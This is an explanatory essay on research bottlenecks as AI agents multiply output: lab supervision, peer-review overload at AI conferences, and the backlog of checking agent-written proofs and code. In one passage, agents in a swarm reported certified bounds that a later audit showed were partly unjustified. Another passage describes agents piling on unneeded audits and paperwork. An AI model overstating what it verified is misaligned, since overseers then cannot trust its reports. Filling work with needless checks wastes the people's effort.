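China reopened to the West in 1978 and began sending large numbers of students to American doctoral programmes. Students tend to work with advisers of their own ethnic background, so Chinese-American advisers gained access to many more students for reasons unrelated to their ability. Borjas, Doran and Shen (2018), in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, compared them with similar advisers who were not Chinese-American and found that the Chinese-American advisers became more productive. Doctoral programmes were relatively fixed in size, so the other advisers mentored fewer students, and their own research output fell. The gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out.

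Economists interpret this as crowding out. The finding also suggests that advisers had attention to spare. If their time had already been the limit, losing a student should have barely reduced their output, yet they published less. The limit was the number of doctoral places. The finding covers only the ordinary range in mathematics, where an adviser has a handful of students, and the newcomers were probably easier to direct because they shared a language with their advisers.

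The second shock brought in people who were already leads. For most of the Soviet period, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West and developed different specialities. In 1984–89 they published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. After 1992 more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and a large fraction settled in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet mathematics to those whose work did not.

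The first group's output fell after the émigrés arrived. The group produced fewer highly successful papers, and its weaker members were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. They also compared countries, some of which had received few émigrés but shared the same international journals. The differences suggest that competition for jobs and for journal pages each reduced output.

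Experienced leads joined American mathematics and brought their own questions, but the number of papers published stayed roughly the same because universities had not created enough new posts and journals had not added enough pages. Mathematicians may have discovered more than the paper count shows, since fixed journal space limits how much they can publish.

### How a laboratory stretches its PI

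In the British data, the line stayed straight up to a group of 31, many more people than one person could guide closely every day. Laboratories manage groups this large in several ways.

The most important factor is layers of supervision. A PI with five postdocs, each supervising three students, has a group of 20 but regularly talks to five of them. The postdocs answer daily questions, catch most mistakes, and bring the PI only the decisions they can't make. But most groups are flatter than this. The average British group had 2.1 postdocs and 3.0 doctoral students, so a typical postdoc supervised one or two students at most.

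In a lab with layers, the PI learns about the work from summaries. A PI who sees the raw images may notice something odd about the scarred tissue that a postdoc's slide leaves out. The NIH's notice cites research that associates larger and more complex teams with less innovative work. Good Science Project points out that one of the cited papers measured hierarchy, which it inferred from the words used for each author's role, such as "conceive" or "assisted", and that other cited papers found small teams more disruptive on average. It adds that science also needs incremental work. A PI with a hundred agents would lead a far more hierarchical team than any in those studies.

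Supervising agents could form a layer of their own today, at least to hand out tasks to other agents and condense their reports. The section on how agents choose questions covers whether they can also do the postdoc's more valuable job of rejecting hopeless lines of work before the PI hears of them. Postdocs also bring different training to their disagreements with the PI, and sometimes come from a different country. A supervising agent built on the same model as the agents below it may miss what they miss.

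Laboratories also divide the work. One person runs the microscope, another does the statistics, and the PI doesn't have to explain either technique to everyone. Dividing the work saves less time with agents, which are already trained in most techniques that exist in writing, though someone still has to tell them how the group does things.

Of the ways a lead directs many researchers, written protocols probably carry over best to AI agents. A PI who spends a day writing down how to process tissue samples doesn't have to explain it again to each later student, and an agent can follow the document a thousand times with almost no extra work from the PI. But agents can also repeat a protocol's mistakes. If a fibrosis group's protocol forgets to match patients by age, every agent that uses it will produce the same misleading comparison. In a human group, a student might ask about the omission.

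### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Agents free a lead from much of a PI's usual work. They don't need reference letters, career advice or encouragement after a failed experiment, and nobody has to win a $345,000 grant to keep them employed. If grant-writing and personnel matters take half of a PI's working time, removing them would double the time available for direction. Some of that saving would be lost because computing and laboratory work still need funding, and if agents write the proposals, each PI may submit more of them.

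Agents need questions and correction much more often than students do. A doctoral student may take two years to answer one question, while an agent that answers it in a day needs another the next day. Human groups got by with little direction partly because their members worked slowly. Finished projects are therefore a better basis for comparison, and by that measure even the largest human groups are small. The line fitted to the British data predicts about 13 papers a year for a group of 31, and the most prolific PI in the sample had 177 in five years, or about 35 a year.

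Suppose a PI spends 1,000 hours a year directing research. That comes to about 230 hours per paper in a group of seven and about 75 in a group of 31, a drop of two thirds. Yet Cook and colleagues found that journal standing and citations rise very slightly with group size. Leads can evidently spread their time much more thinly than most do, though, as noted earlier, the PIs with big groups may be unusually good at it. If agents finish one paper every working day, the PI has four hours for each, and these studies of human groups provide no evidence about what happens with so little time per paper.

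Students also need less direction over time. After three years, a good student knows which results the PI will distrust and no longer has to ask. An agent that starts each task from written instructions has to be given that knowledge again in some form, unless it can remember corrections from earlier projects.

More leads could make up for the limits of each one, and the doubling left plenty of trained people who never got a group. Agents make it cheaper to give them one, since a new lead no longer needs a payroll. But Cook and colleagues warn that recruiting more PIs would probably lower their average quality, and Catalini and colleagues' work suggests that people who never do the labour may not learn to direct it. Even without those problems, the new leads would be sending more papers to journals that have not grown, as the Soviet mathematicians did.

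## Peer review when submissions outgrow reviewers

A journal or conference that receives more papers needs more reviews, and somebody has to write them. The load on each reviewer is

$$\text{reviews per reviewer} = \frac{\text{submissions}\times\text{reviews per paper}}{\text{reviewers}}$$

If premise 3 holds for review, the number of reviewers grows more slowly than the number of papers, and the load on each reviewer rises until the venue settles for fewer or worse reviews. AI research conferences are a good place to test this because they have grown very fast and their organisers publish head counts.

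NeurIPS received 9,467 main-track submissions in 2020 and more than twice as many in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026). That is about four reviews per paper and just over four per reviewer.

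The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a conference that covers the whole field. The main track of its January 2026 meeting received nearly 29,000 papers, and about 23,000 remained after the organisers removed those that broke the submission rules. According to AAAI (2026), this was nearly twice the number reviewed the year before, while the programme committee nearly tripled to over 28,000 members.

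ACL Rolling Review reviews papers for several computational-linguistics conferences in cycles through the year. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), it compares figures from the January and May cycles.

| | Submissions | Reviewers | Papers per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.08 |
| AAAI 2026 | about 23,000 | over 28,000 | 0.8 |
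| ACL Rolling Review, January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 1.2 |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 1.6 |

The AAAI figure flatters the conference a little, because its committee includes senior members who oversee reviews instead of writing them.

ACL Rolling Review fits premise 3 well. In four months its submissions rose by 62% and its reviewers by 23%. The number of qualified area chairs, the experienced researchers who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, went from 1,415 to 1,424. Part of the jump in submissions is probably seasonal, because authors can choose their cycle and the organisers ask them to use the quieter ones. But a busy season should also bring in more area chairs, and their number hardly changed.

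AAAI is evidence against the view that the supply of reviewers is close to fixed. The conference tripled its committee in a year, outpacing the growth in submissions, and the number of papers per member fell by about a third.

### Where 28,000 reviewers came from

AAAI expected everyone who submitted a paper to join the reviewer pool unless extenuating circumstances prevented it, and chose committee members from the pool based on their research experience. The 2026 meeting had more than 75,000 distinct authors to draw on.

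This method works at any scale. Suppose the average author has $p$ papers at a conference, the average paper has $a$ authors, and each paper gets $r$ reviews. If all the authors share the reviewing equally, each of them owes

$$\frac{r\,p}{a}$$

reviews. The size of the field has dropped out. With 29,000 papers, 75,000 authors and three reviews per paper, an AAAI author would owe about 1.2 reviews. A conference that doubles because twice as many people take part can ask exactly as much of each person as before.

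If only a share $q$ of the authors can judge other people's work, the load on each of them is $rp/(aq)$, and $q$ falls when many newcomers join a field. ICLR made this argument when it explained its submission rules for 2027. In a field of constant size, it expects the number of qualified reviewers to settle at enough to cover every paper. In a field that grows very quickly, newcomers outnumber experts, and there may not be enough qualified reviewers for everything people want to publish.

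AAAI seems to have had enough reviewer hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira allowed three working days to check each paper from their agent swarms. At that rate, one careful check of every AAAI paper would take 69,000 working days, or about two and a half days per committee member, which is not an outrageous request. But a paper on planning algorithms needs a reviewer who knows planning algorithms, and the member with time to check it may know only computer vision.

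The NeurIPS chairs describe what happens when papers become harder to match with suitable reviewers. In 2025 they had to take more area chairs from self-nominations, so more area chairs were new to the job. Submissions now range from statistical physics to psychology, and even experienced reviewers may struggle with new topics such as large language models, because the expert community is still forming. The chairs also saw reviewers raise their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stay silent or critical in the private discussion. The chairs took this as a sign of fatigue.

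The most sought-after reviewers are also hard to recruit. To select its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from past years' lists of top reviewers, and recruited 353. At that rate, a conference that wants twice as many top reviewers would have to invite twice as many people, and the pool of past top reviewers is limited.

Requiring authors to review one another also lets them trade favours. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review. AAAI (2026) received reports of authors agreeing to bid on each other's papers, and it will bar its assignment algorithm from pairing two people who have done so. In 2025, similar worries led NeurIPS to rely less on bids and more on automatic matching, which its chairs think added noise.

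### How conferences ration review

A journal that runs short of reviewers can let papers wait, but a conference has a venue and a date, so a shortage has to affect something other than waiting time. The NeurIPS chairs explain, for example, that they could not let authors answer late objections from area chairs, because doing so fairly would have added weeks to the schedule.

In May, ACL Rolling Review had to decide quickly how to share out reviewing work. It considered giving every qualified author the same load, but instead lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more work to people with several submissions. The organisers acknowledged that this might harm the quality of review. They also refused to lighten anyone's load, because they could not find volunteers to take over the work, and offered to let authors withdraw their papers without penalty. That refusal is better evidence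 than the head counts that a shortage of reviewers was limiting the process, because it shows that the organisers had no spare people willing to review unpaid.

Compulsory reviewing also has to produce enough reviews, and the rules often fall short. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required every submission to have at least one author registered to review at least three papers. Authors with three or more submissions had to review at least six. But each paper needed about four reviews, so the rule guaranteed at most three of them. Prolific authors also owed few reviews relative to the number they used. Someone with ten papers used about forty reviews and owed six, though their co-authors may have owed some as well. ACL Rolling Review's heavier load for multiple submitters corrects this by requiring reviews for each paper.

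Venues back these duties with penalties. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, may reject all of a reviewer's own papers if the reviewer fails in their duties, and that it offers free registration to the top quarter of reviewers. NeurIPS rejected papers in 11 cases in 2025 because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. These measures probably get more reviews in on time. They are less likely to get careful ones, since an organiser can easily see a missed deadline but has to read the paper to notice a lazy review.

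AAAI reduced the number of human reviews instead. Under its published process for the 2026 meeting, every paper was to have three reviewers in the first round, but its instructions to reviewers describe two human reviews and one AI review with no score or recommendation. Across 23,000 papers, that is 23,000 fewer human reviews. The programme chairs, Chad Jenkins and Matthew Taylor (2026), confirm the minimum of two in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, say that papers promoted to the second round got at least three, and put the number of papers at nearly 26,000. The AI reviews, which the section on handing review to AI assesses, came from a pilot that Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*.

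For 2027, some conferences are limiting submissions as well. Each author may submit at most 10 papers to AAAI and 20 to ICLR. ICLR will also allow only one submission from a group in which nobody has published in a major machine-learning conference or journal. If authors exceed these limits, ICLR will reject the surplus at random.

These caps will probably remove few papers. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026. About 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewer list, and in about 40% of those an author had submitted more than one such paper. The new-author limit would therefore have affected roughly 8% of submissions and removed fewer, because each author could still submit one. ICLR expects much higher numbers for 2027, so the caps may do more to prevent a surge than to reduce the present load. ICLR acknowledges that they also create an incentive to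 add an established researcher's name to a paper as a gift, in which case the limit would restrict only authors who can't find a researcher willing to be added.

ICML is trying to discourage splitting one piece of work into many papers. It requires authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, and it may reject all the papers of anyone involved in such abuse, including group leaders who knew nothing about it. This gives group leaders a reason to read what their groups submit, which moves some of the checking back to the people who produced the work.

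### Journals and the invitation problem

Journals publish fewer numbers about themselves, and most of the available ones come from companies that sell them services. *Peer Review Triage* (Heckner Swain, 2026), written by an executive at one such company, Silverchair, uses the company's data to report that submissions rose by about 68% between 2018 and 2025, and that in early 2026 they were up to 34% higher than in the same period a year earlier. Editors now need to send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review.

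Reviewers accept a much smaller share of invitations than they did in 2018, but they may be writing about as many reviews as before. For example, the computational biologist Stephen Turner writes in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026) that he reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months while turning down more requests than ever.

So the falling rate is weak evidence that the supply of reviewers is shrinking, and fairly good evidence that it is not keeping up. Editors are also rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. They desk-rejected 1.7 papers for every one they accepted in 2022 and 2.5 in 2025. Heckner Swain thinks it is impossible to tell from these figures whether editors are protecting their standards or hurrying because of the queue. If AI has made weak papers more common, for instance, a careful editor with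 plenty of reviewers would also reject more of them.

Turner and his colleagues submitted a survey of how bioinformaticians package their software, and the journal rejected it without review. The editors wrote that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace" with submissions. They passed no judgement on the work, so this is a clear case of the reviewer shortage. Turner does not name the journal, and one letter cannot show how common the practice is.

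### How good review was before the rush

Overload does less damage if reviews were never very reliable. NeurIPS tested the reliability of its reviews in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees reached opposite verdicts on about a quarter of the papers, and a second run would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the first accepted.

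Two committees that each accept 250 of the same 1,000 papers, close to the NeurIPS acceptance rate in 2025, would pick the same 250 if their judgement were perfect and identical. If they chose at random, they would have about 63 papers in common. The real committees would have about 125 in common, a third of the way from random choice to perfect agreement.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. ICLR considers correctness mostly objective, but significance entirely subjective and a matter of the field's taste. Two competent reviewers can agree that a theorem is true and disagree about whether it matters. The experiments do not show how much of the disagreement was about significance. They also measure consistency, so they would not detect an error that both committees missed.

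Reviewers also check less than outsiders may suppose. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question can always establish whether a result is correct, new and useful. In their own study, researchers graded AI agents' attempts at a question that the researchers had just spent months answering. This took days per paper, which was one reason the study covered only two.

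Review capacity means the number of results that people can check to a stated standard, and the standard at conferences was already modest. A venue can therefore keep its count of reviews steady while the standard slips, and the usual statistics would not show it. The NeurIPS chairs are optimistic that their 2025 decisions met the standards of earlier years, and note that the acceptance rate, 24.5%, was similar. But a committee can accept a quarter of the papers whatever their quality. ICLR offers similar reassurance that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions in the usual way, but if the reviews got worse, decisions that follow them would too. Repeating the two-committee experiment at today's size would be more informative.

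### Reviews that nobody wrote

The number of reviews also no longer shows how many times people read the papers. Heckner Swain cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers reported using AI for peer review tasks. That figure includes uses ranging from polishing sentences to having AI do the whole review.

ICLR faced complaints about reviewers' use of language models midway through its 2026 review process. The organisers reminded everyone that reviewers had to disclose any use of a language model and remained responsible for what it wrote (ICLR, 2025). They then ran two AI-text detectors on all of the more than 75,000 reviews. When both detectors classed a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair, who could treat this as one sign of a poor review. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for low quality are removed from the pool.

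Requiring both detectors to agree makes a false accusation less likely, but it also lets more AI-written reviews through. A harder problem is that detectors examine wording. One reviewer may read a paper closely, note objections and have a model write them up, while another may paste the paper into a model and submit whatever comes back. A detector might not distinguish the two reviews, although only the first contains any human judgement. ICLR calls the detectors' accuracy far from perfect and did not want to penalise reviewers who made sound judgements but used a model for the writing. Its four reviews per paper are therefore an upper limit on the human attention each paper received.

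AI-written papers take up reviewers' attention and also create new checking work for conference organisers. ICLR found many submissions that cited papers that do not exist, and it used a program to look for more. The program raised many false alarms, such as a foreign-language paper cited under a translated title, so at least three people examined each paper it flagged.

### More people or more papers each

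The dates suggest that AI did not cause all of this growth. ICLR says that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could play a substantial part in it. NeurIPS submissions grew by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, more than doubled its submissions in five years and received 16,092 in 2026, up 24% on 2025, according to Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Some of AAAI's doubling may have been due to its location. The 2026 meeting, in Singapore, was the first outside North America. Its chairs had worried that the move would reduce submissions, but about 20,000 came from China.

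More recent growth looks harder to explain by new researchers alone. Journal submissions rose by about 8% a year from 2018 to 2025, then by up to 34% in early 2026. Submissions to ACL Rolling Review rose by 62% in four months, faster than a field can train that many more researchers, though the timing of deadlines and resubmissions of rejected papers could account for some of the rise. The organisers describe the surplus as papers submitted in good faith by a community that has become too productive for its reviewing system.

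The share of papers that AI wrote is not the same as the share that exist because of AI. The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, bars papers with too little human work in them. After running a detector on the submissions, NeurIPS (2026) decided to reject 178 of them (18.4%) and to request evidence of human involvement for another 12.7%. Some of these authors would presumably have written a paper anyway, more slowly. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 sources by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction. Several observational studies, including one by Gartenberg and colleagues (2026), link the use of language models to more research output, more submissions and more pressure on reviewers. But easier writing does not by itself establish that AI caused the increase.

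The reviewing formula suggests a way to separate the two. New researchers raise the number of distinct authors, while a tool that lets each researcher write more raises $p$, the number of papers per author. If conferences published both figures every year, readers could see which is growing. The test would miss newcomers whom AI has brought in, and ICLR thinks there are a fair number of these. It describes users who do not know a field's literature and cannot verify a paper's claims, but can now generate something that looks like a publication. Of the 2026 papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors, the conference rejected a quarter before review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though it says many of them were excellent.

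The two kinds of growth affect premise 3 differently. A newcomer who submits a paper becomes a reviewer after some years of experience, but a second paper from an existing author only adds work for reviewers. If agents let each AAAI author submit ten times as many papers, with the same number of co-authors on each, every author would have to write about 12 reviews for a single conference. That is nearly as many as Turner wrote for his journal in six months, and he thinks he spends too much time reviewing.

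## Checking what agents produce: the backlog in mathematics, science and software

Gusev and Bernal Neira do not claim to have checked most of the 53 items from their agent swarms, whereas a conference reviewer receives papers whose authors have at least claimed to check them. The collection therefore shows how much effort checking takes when only the agents have done any beforehand.

### What went into the swarm runs and what came out

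The agents usually collected papers on their field into a local folder before receiving a research prompt. An early prompt asked for any new theoretical results in mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a branch of optimisation that combines whole-number choices, such as how many pumps to install, with curved relationships, such as how pressure falls along a pipe. It told the agents to file anything worth keeping, including negative results, and ended with "Don't stop until I interrupt you or you hit usage limits" and a reminder to aim for more impact. A later prompt used Bernal Neira's research interests to define what was relevant, allowed 15 agents to work at once, and required agents with no memory of the work to verify the results. Neither prompt named a theorem to prove or a method to try.

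The two researchers paid $800 a month for four subscriptions, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. A tracker estimated that the same usage would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use rates for the first four weeks, or about $280 per item.

The drafts fill 1,699 pages, of which 1,504 concern two areas of optimisation. Of the 45 potential papers, 22 are complete drafts, nine share one long summary document, and 14 exist only as notes. The eight laboratory programmes are proposals whose experiments nobody has run. Most of the claimed advances are ordinary, such as a sharper constant in a known bound, though a few are claimed proofs or disproofs of published conjectures. The researchers roughly estimate that the agents used more computation writing up results than finding them, partly because the writing prompt called for five fresh reviewers at every stage.

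Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge that three working days per item is probably too little for a person to check this material. A reader with 160 days would have to check about 11 pages of new technical work a day, as well as the 18 items that exist only as notes. If a qualified reader costs $500 a day, those 160 days would cost $80,000, about five times the pay-per-use price of producing the material and a hundred times the monthly subscription bill.

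### What the partial check shows

Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part of the drafts they have checked. They expect the drafts to do about as well in review as a batch of human submissions, with some failing, but they call this an expectation and not a finding.

A partial check that finds no serious errors can still leave many undetected. Suppose the researchers had read ten of the 53 items, chosen at random. If 12 of the 53 contained a serious error, the researchers would still have picked none of those 12 about one time in 17. A clean result from a sample chosen for convenience would be weaker evidence. The agents also wrote some of their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, but the researchers have not yet compared the formal statements with the claims in the drafts.

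One episode shows why early claims of success need a second look. The agents built a program that computes lower bounds for optimisation problems, along with certificates that a separate program can check. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 standard test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. When the agents rechecked the old records, 188 bounds passed, and a new run brought the total to 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but the recheck left about three in ten of the original 269 without justification. Someone who read only the first report might reasonably have accepted the bounds because a program had checked them.

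### How a backlog grows

A review backlog consists of the results that exist but that nobody has yet checked to a stated standard. It grows by production minus review capacity:

$$B_{t+1} = \max(0,\; B_t + P_t - R_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the backlog at the start of month $t$, $P_t$ is the number of results that arrive during the month, and $R_t$ is the number that reviewers can check in that time.

Suppose the swarms' 53 items were one month's output. One full-time reader, spending three days on each item, would clear about seven in a month of 20 working days, so the backlog would grow by about 46 a month. Eight readers would keep it from growing. If the agents then doubled their output, those eight readers would fall behind by 53 items a month.

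The standard of review affects the backlog as much as the number of readers does. At half a day per item, which is closer to what a conference reviewer gives a paper, one person could review the whole collection in a little over five weeks. The backlog would look much smaller, but the reviewer would catch fewer errors.

An unchecked result does little harm until someone uses it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) reserves the term verification debt for checking that people still owe on something they have already used in a later claim or decision. The fibrosis group adds to its backlog if it files away an agent's guess about a protein, but it takes on debt if it orders six months of cell cultures because of that guess. An error in the guess would then affect everything that relies on the cultures. Celik and Al-Hashimi want researchers to record which claims depend on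 which, and to have a named person do the outstanding checks, or knowingly accept the debt, before any consequential step. A swarm of agents can create this debt by itself, because the agents build on their own earlier results, which no person has read.

### How much checking it takes to find one good result

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom's online database records which ones are still open. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems that the database listed as open. An AI checker flagged 212 of the attempted solutions as candidates, and human experts then judged whether these were correct and novel.

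They reached a clear grade on 200 of the candidates. Of these, 63 were correct, and 13 of the correct ones were meaningful. A sound proof can still answer a reading of the question that Erdős never intended, so checking for correctness removed only some of the useless candidates. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, and five seemed to be new.

The experts graded about 15 candidates for each meaningful answer and 40 for each new one. The AI checker cut the number they had to grade from 700 to 212, but nobody knows how many good solutions it rejected.

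Novelty was hard to settle even after the experts had finished. A week after first posting the paper, Feng and colleagues reclassified one solution as a rediscovery, reducing the number of new solutions from six to five. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces a proof from its training data without identifying the source. An expert can check every line of such a proof without discovering that it is old. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty. If so, the scarce skill in this project was knowing the literature.

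Other projects have kept the human work of selection manageable by having people review only part of the output, leaving the rest with machine grades only. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a system that drew about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and picked out 77 results by automated grading. Experts reviewed fifteen of them, and one later turned out to be already known. ScientistTwo, a machine-learning system from Google, reported improvements on 86 of 107 published problems, and human reviewers read 33 of its papers.

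### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. According to the proof, a smooth outside force can make some quantity in a fluid become infinite within a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The proof does not address the version without an outside force, which many mathematicians care more about. Translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and checking it took another 17 hours.

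People have needed much longer. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said that the problem had apparently been settled and that it would deliberately not rush its own evaluation. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed by late September that the proof was technically correct, but they found the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

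In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported that the Lean code does not match OpenAI's written proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the problem as unlikely to be fatal. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Other groups reading the manuscript told *Scientific American* that it does not seem to follow the approach of two Spanish mathematicians, although OpenAI's account had suggested it did. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported their doubts in *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, along with one mathematician's suspicion that OpenAI published the proof before understanding it.

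Two months after the announcement, no one had reported a fatal error, and confidence in the result rested more on the code than on the paper. Several independent groups had spent weeks on this one result, which many people badly wanted to understand.

In early October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. Celik and Al-Hashimi count 372 families of problems among them, recorded at different stages of verification, and note that OpenAI has since revised or withdrawn some entries. At three days per manuscript, one person would need nearly ten years to check them all, or about five years if the manuscripts in each family overlap enough for one check to cover them. OpenAI has set up an advisory group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to help coordinate the release of its results. The checking falls to whichever mathematicians take an interest, and IT之家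 reports that they widely expect to need years just to digest the collection.

Experts' interest in checking results will probably be uneven. Tao describes dozens of AI-generated proofs on the Erdős problems site, many of them probably correct, that no expert has volunteered to vouch for. In several cases the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to judge them.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, rests on firm foundations. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private but gave it to five outside physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, having checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponds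 to the actual problem. They published the code, but they do not claim to fully understand the written proof.

### Tao's five stages

Tao explains why a verified result can still be held up. After a problem is solved, somebody must verify the solution, write it up so that others can follow it, persuade the community to accept and use it, and work it into the textbooks. Mathematicians stated only the first of these five stages, solving the problem, as a goal, because solving a hard problem used to lead to the other four. With agents, Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can verify them, verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can write them up readably, and published proofs to become too numerous for the community to absorb. He adds that long proofs and overworked referees were straining the system before AI arrived.

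The recent results have stopped at different stages. Many of the Erdős submissions are waiting for verification. The Navier–Stokes proof is mostly verified but is held up at exposition. The Yang–Mills committee is convinced by that proof, but there is no exposition that the public can read.

Agents can help with writing, but Tao doubts that smoother prose will solve the problem. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. A polished AI text can give routine and hard steps the same weight. Authors can help others digest a result by describing their insights and false starts, but acceptance still depends on other people's attention. Tao calls getting a result into textbooks the slowest stage.

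His rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even after a computer has verified it. By this rule the swarm collection is mostly unpublishable for now, and the Yang–Mills proof may be too.

Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that people should read verified proofs, but they call that reading learning, not review. The size of the backlog depends on whether it counts as review. An engineer who needs a bound for a pipe network can use a machine-checked theorem without knowing why it holds, so understanding adds nothing to the check. A mathematician mostly wants to use the idea behind the proof elsewhere, and for that purpose the check isn't finished until someone understands it. Pure mathematics may therefore have a long backlog even if every proof is correct.

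### More code, slightly more software

Software teams have an equivalent of refereeing, in which a developer submits a change as a pull request and a colleague traditionally reads it before it goes into the product. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (July 2026) reported 2.09 times as many pull requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% and releases by 30%.

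Review may explain part of the gap, because twice as many pull requests give colleagues twice as much to read, but releases also depend on other work. By Amdahl's formula, a 180% rise in coding output would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else became faster. The other 64% would include review, deciding what to build, testing it with the rest of the system, and waiting for a date that suits customers. Part of the gap may also come from how output is measured rather than from a bottleneck. Agents may split work into smaller changes or write more code for the same feature, and then activity overstates what the developers achieved.

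Teams can also skip review, so it limits output less than it appears to. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, says that companies often ship code even though AI systems produce more of it than any individual could realistically audit. He gives no figures. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention teams in which a person reviews only the changes they judge risky. A company that ships unread code is not waiting for reviewers, although it may have to deal with faults later. Total pull requests and releases cannot separate review delays from other delays. A better test would measure how long pull requests wait for a reviewer and how long finished changes wait for everything else.

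*When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), by one faculty member and seven students at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes eight trials in which agents did research on the software that engineers use to design chips. One trial aimed at a better program for placing components on a chip. The agents produced restricted theorems, analyses and working code, and a computer could score every attempt. The complete program still missed its target of a 5% improvement on both sets of test problems, because improvements to separate parts did not add up to a better whole. Faster review would not have helped, because there was no good result to approve.

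The group also found that agents can check too much. In another trial, four of the 16 recorded human interventions cut back audits and paperwork that had displaced the research. Agents can spend hours confirming things that nobody doubts while the laboratory is still short of useful checks.

The survey of 637 scientists measured checking time directly, though only through self-reports. Respondents saved an average of about seven hours a week, and 46% spent more than a quarter of their saved time checking. For a scientist with average savings, that is more than about 1.75 hours a week. The other 54% spent a quarter or less, so for most respondents checking reduces the gain from AI but doesn't eliminate it. These scientists mostly use AI for parts of their own work, where they already know what a sensible answer looks like. In the swarm runs, two people left the scientific work to the agents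 and faced 160 days of checking. The burden therefore probably depends heavily on how much of the work people hand over, and the survey may describe the mildest case.

### Two cost curves

Catalini and colleagues build the same imbalance into a model of the whole economy. Every task has a cost to automate, which falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify, which depends on human time and experience and on how long it takes to find out whether an answer was right. They call the distance between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap. The gap widens as long as the cost to automate falls faster than the cost to verify, and it determines the verifiable share, the part of agents' work that people can afford to check. Output beyond that share adds activity but not dependable value.

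The two costs sort tasks into four zones.

| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap for agents** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard for agents** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

An agreed analysis that a second program can rerun belongs in the safe industrial zone. Growing the fibrosis group's cell cultures is probably artisan work, and a PI's sense of which disease to study is close to pure tacit knowledge. Most of the swarm drafts fall into the runaway risk zone because producing one cost about $280 at pay-per-use rates and checking one takes three days.

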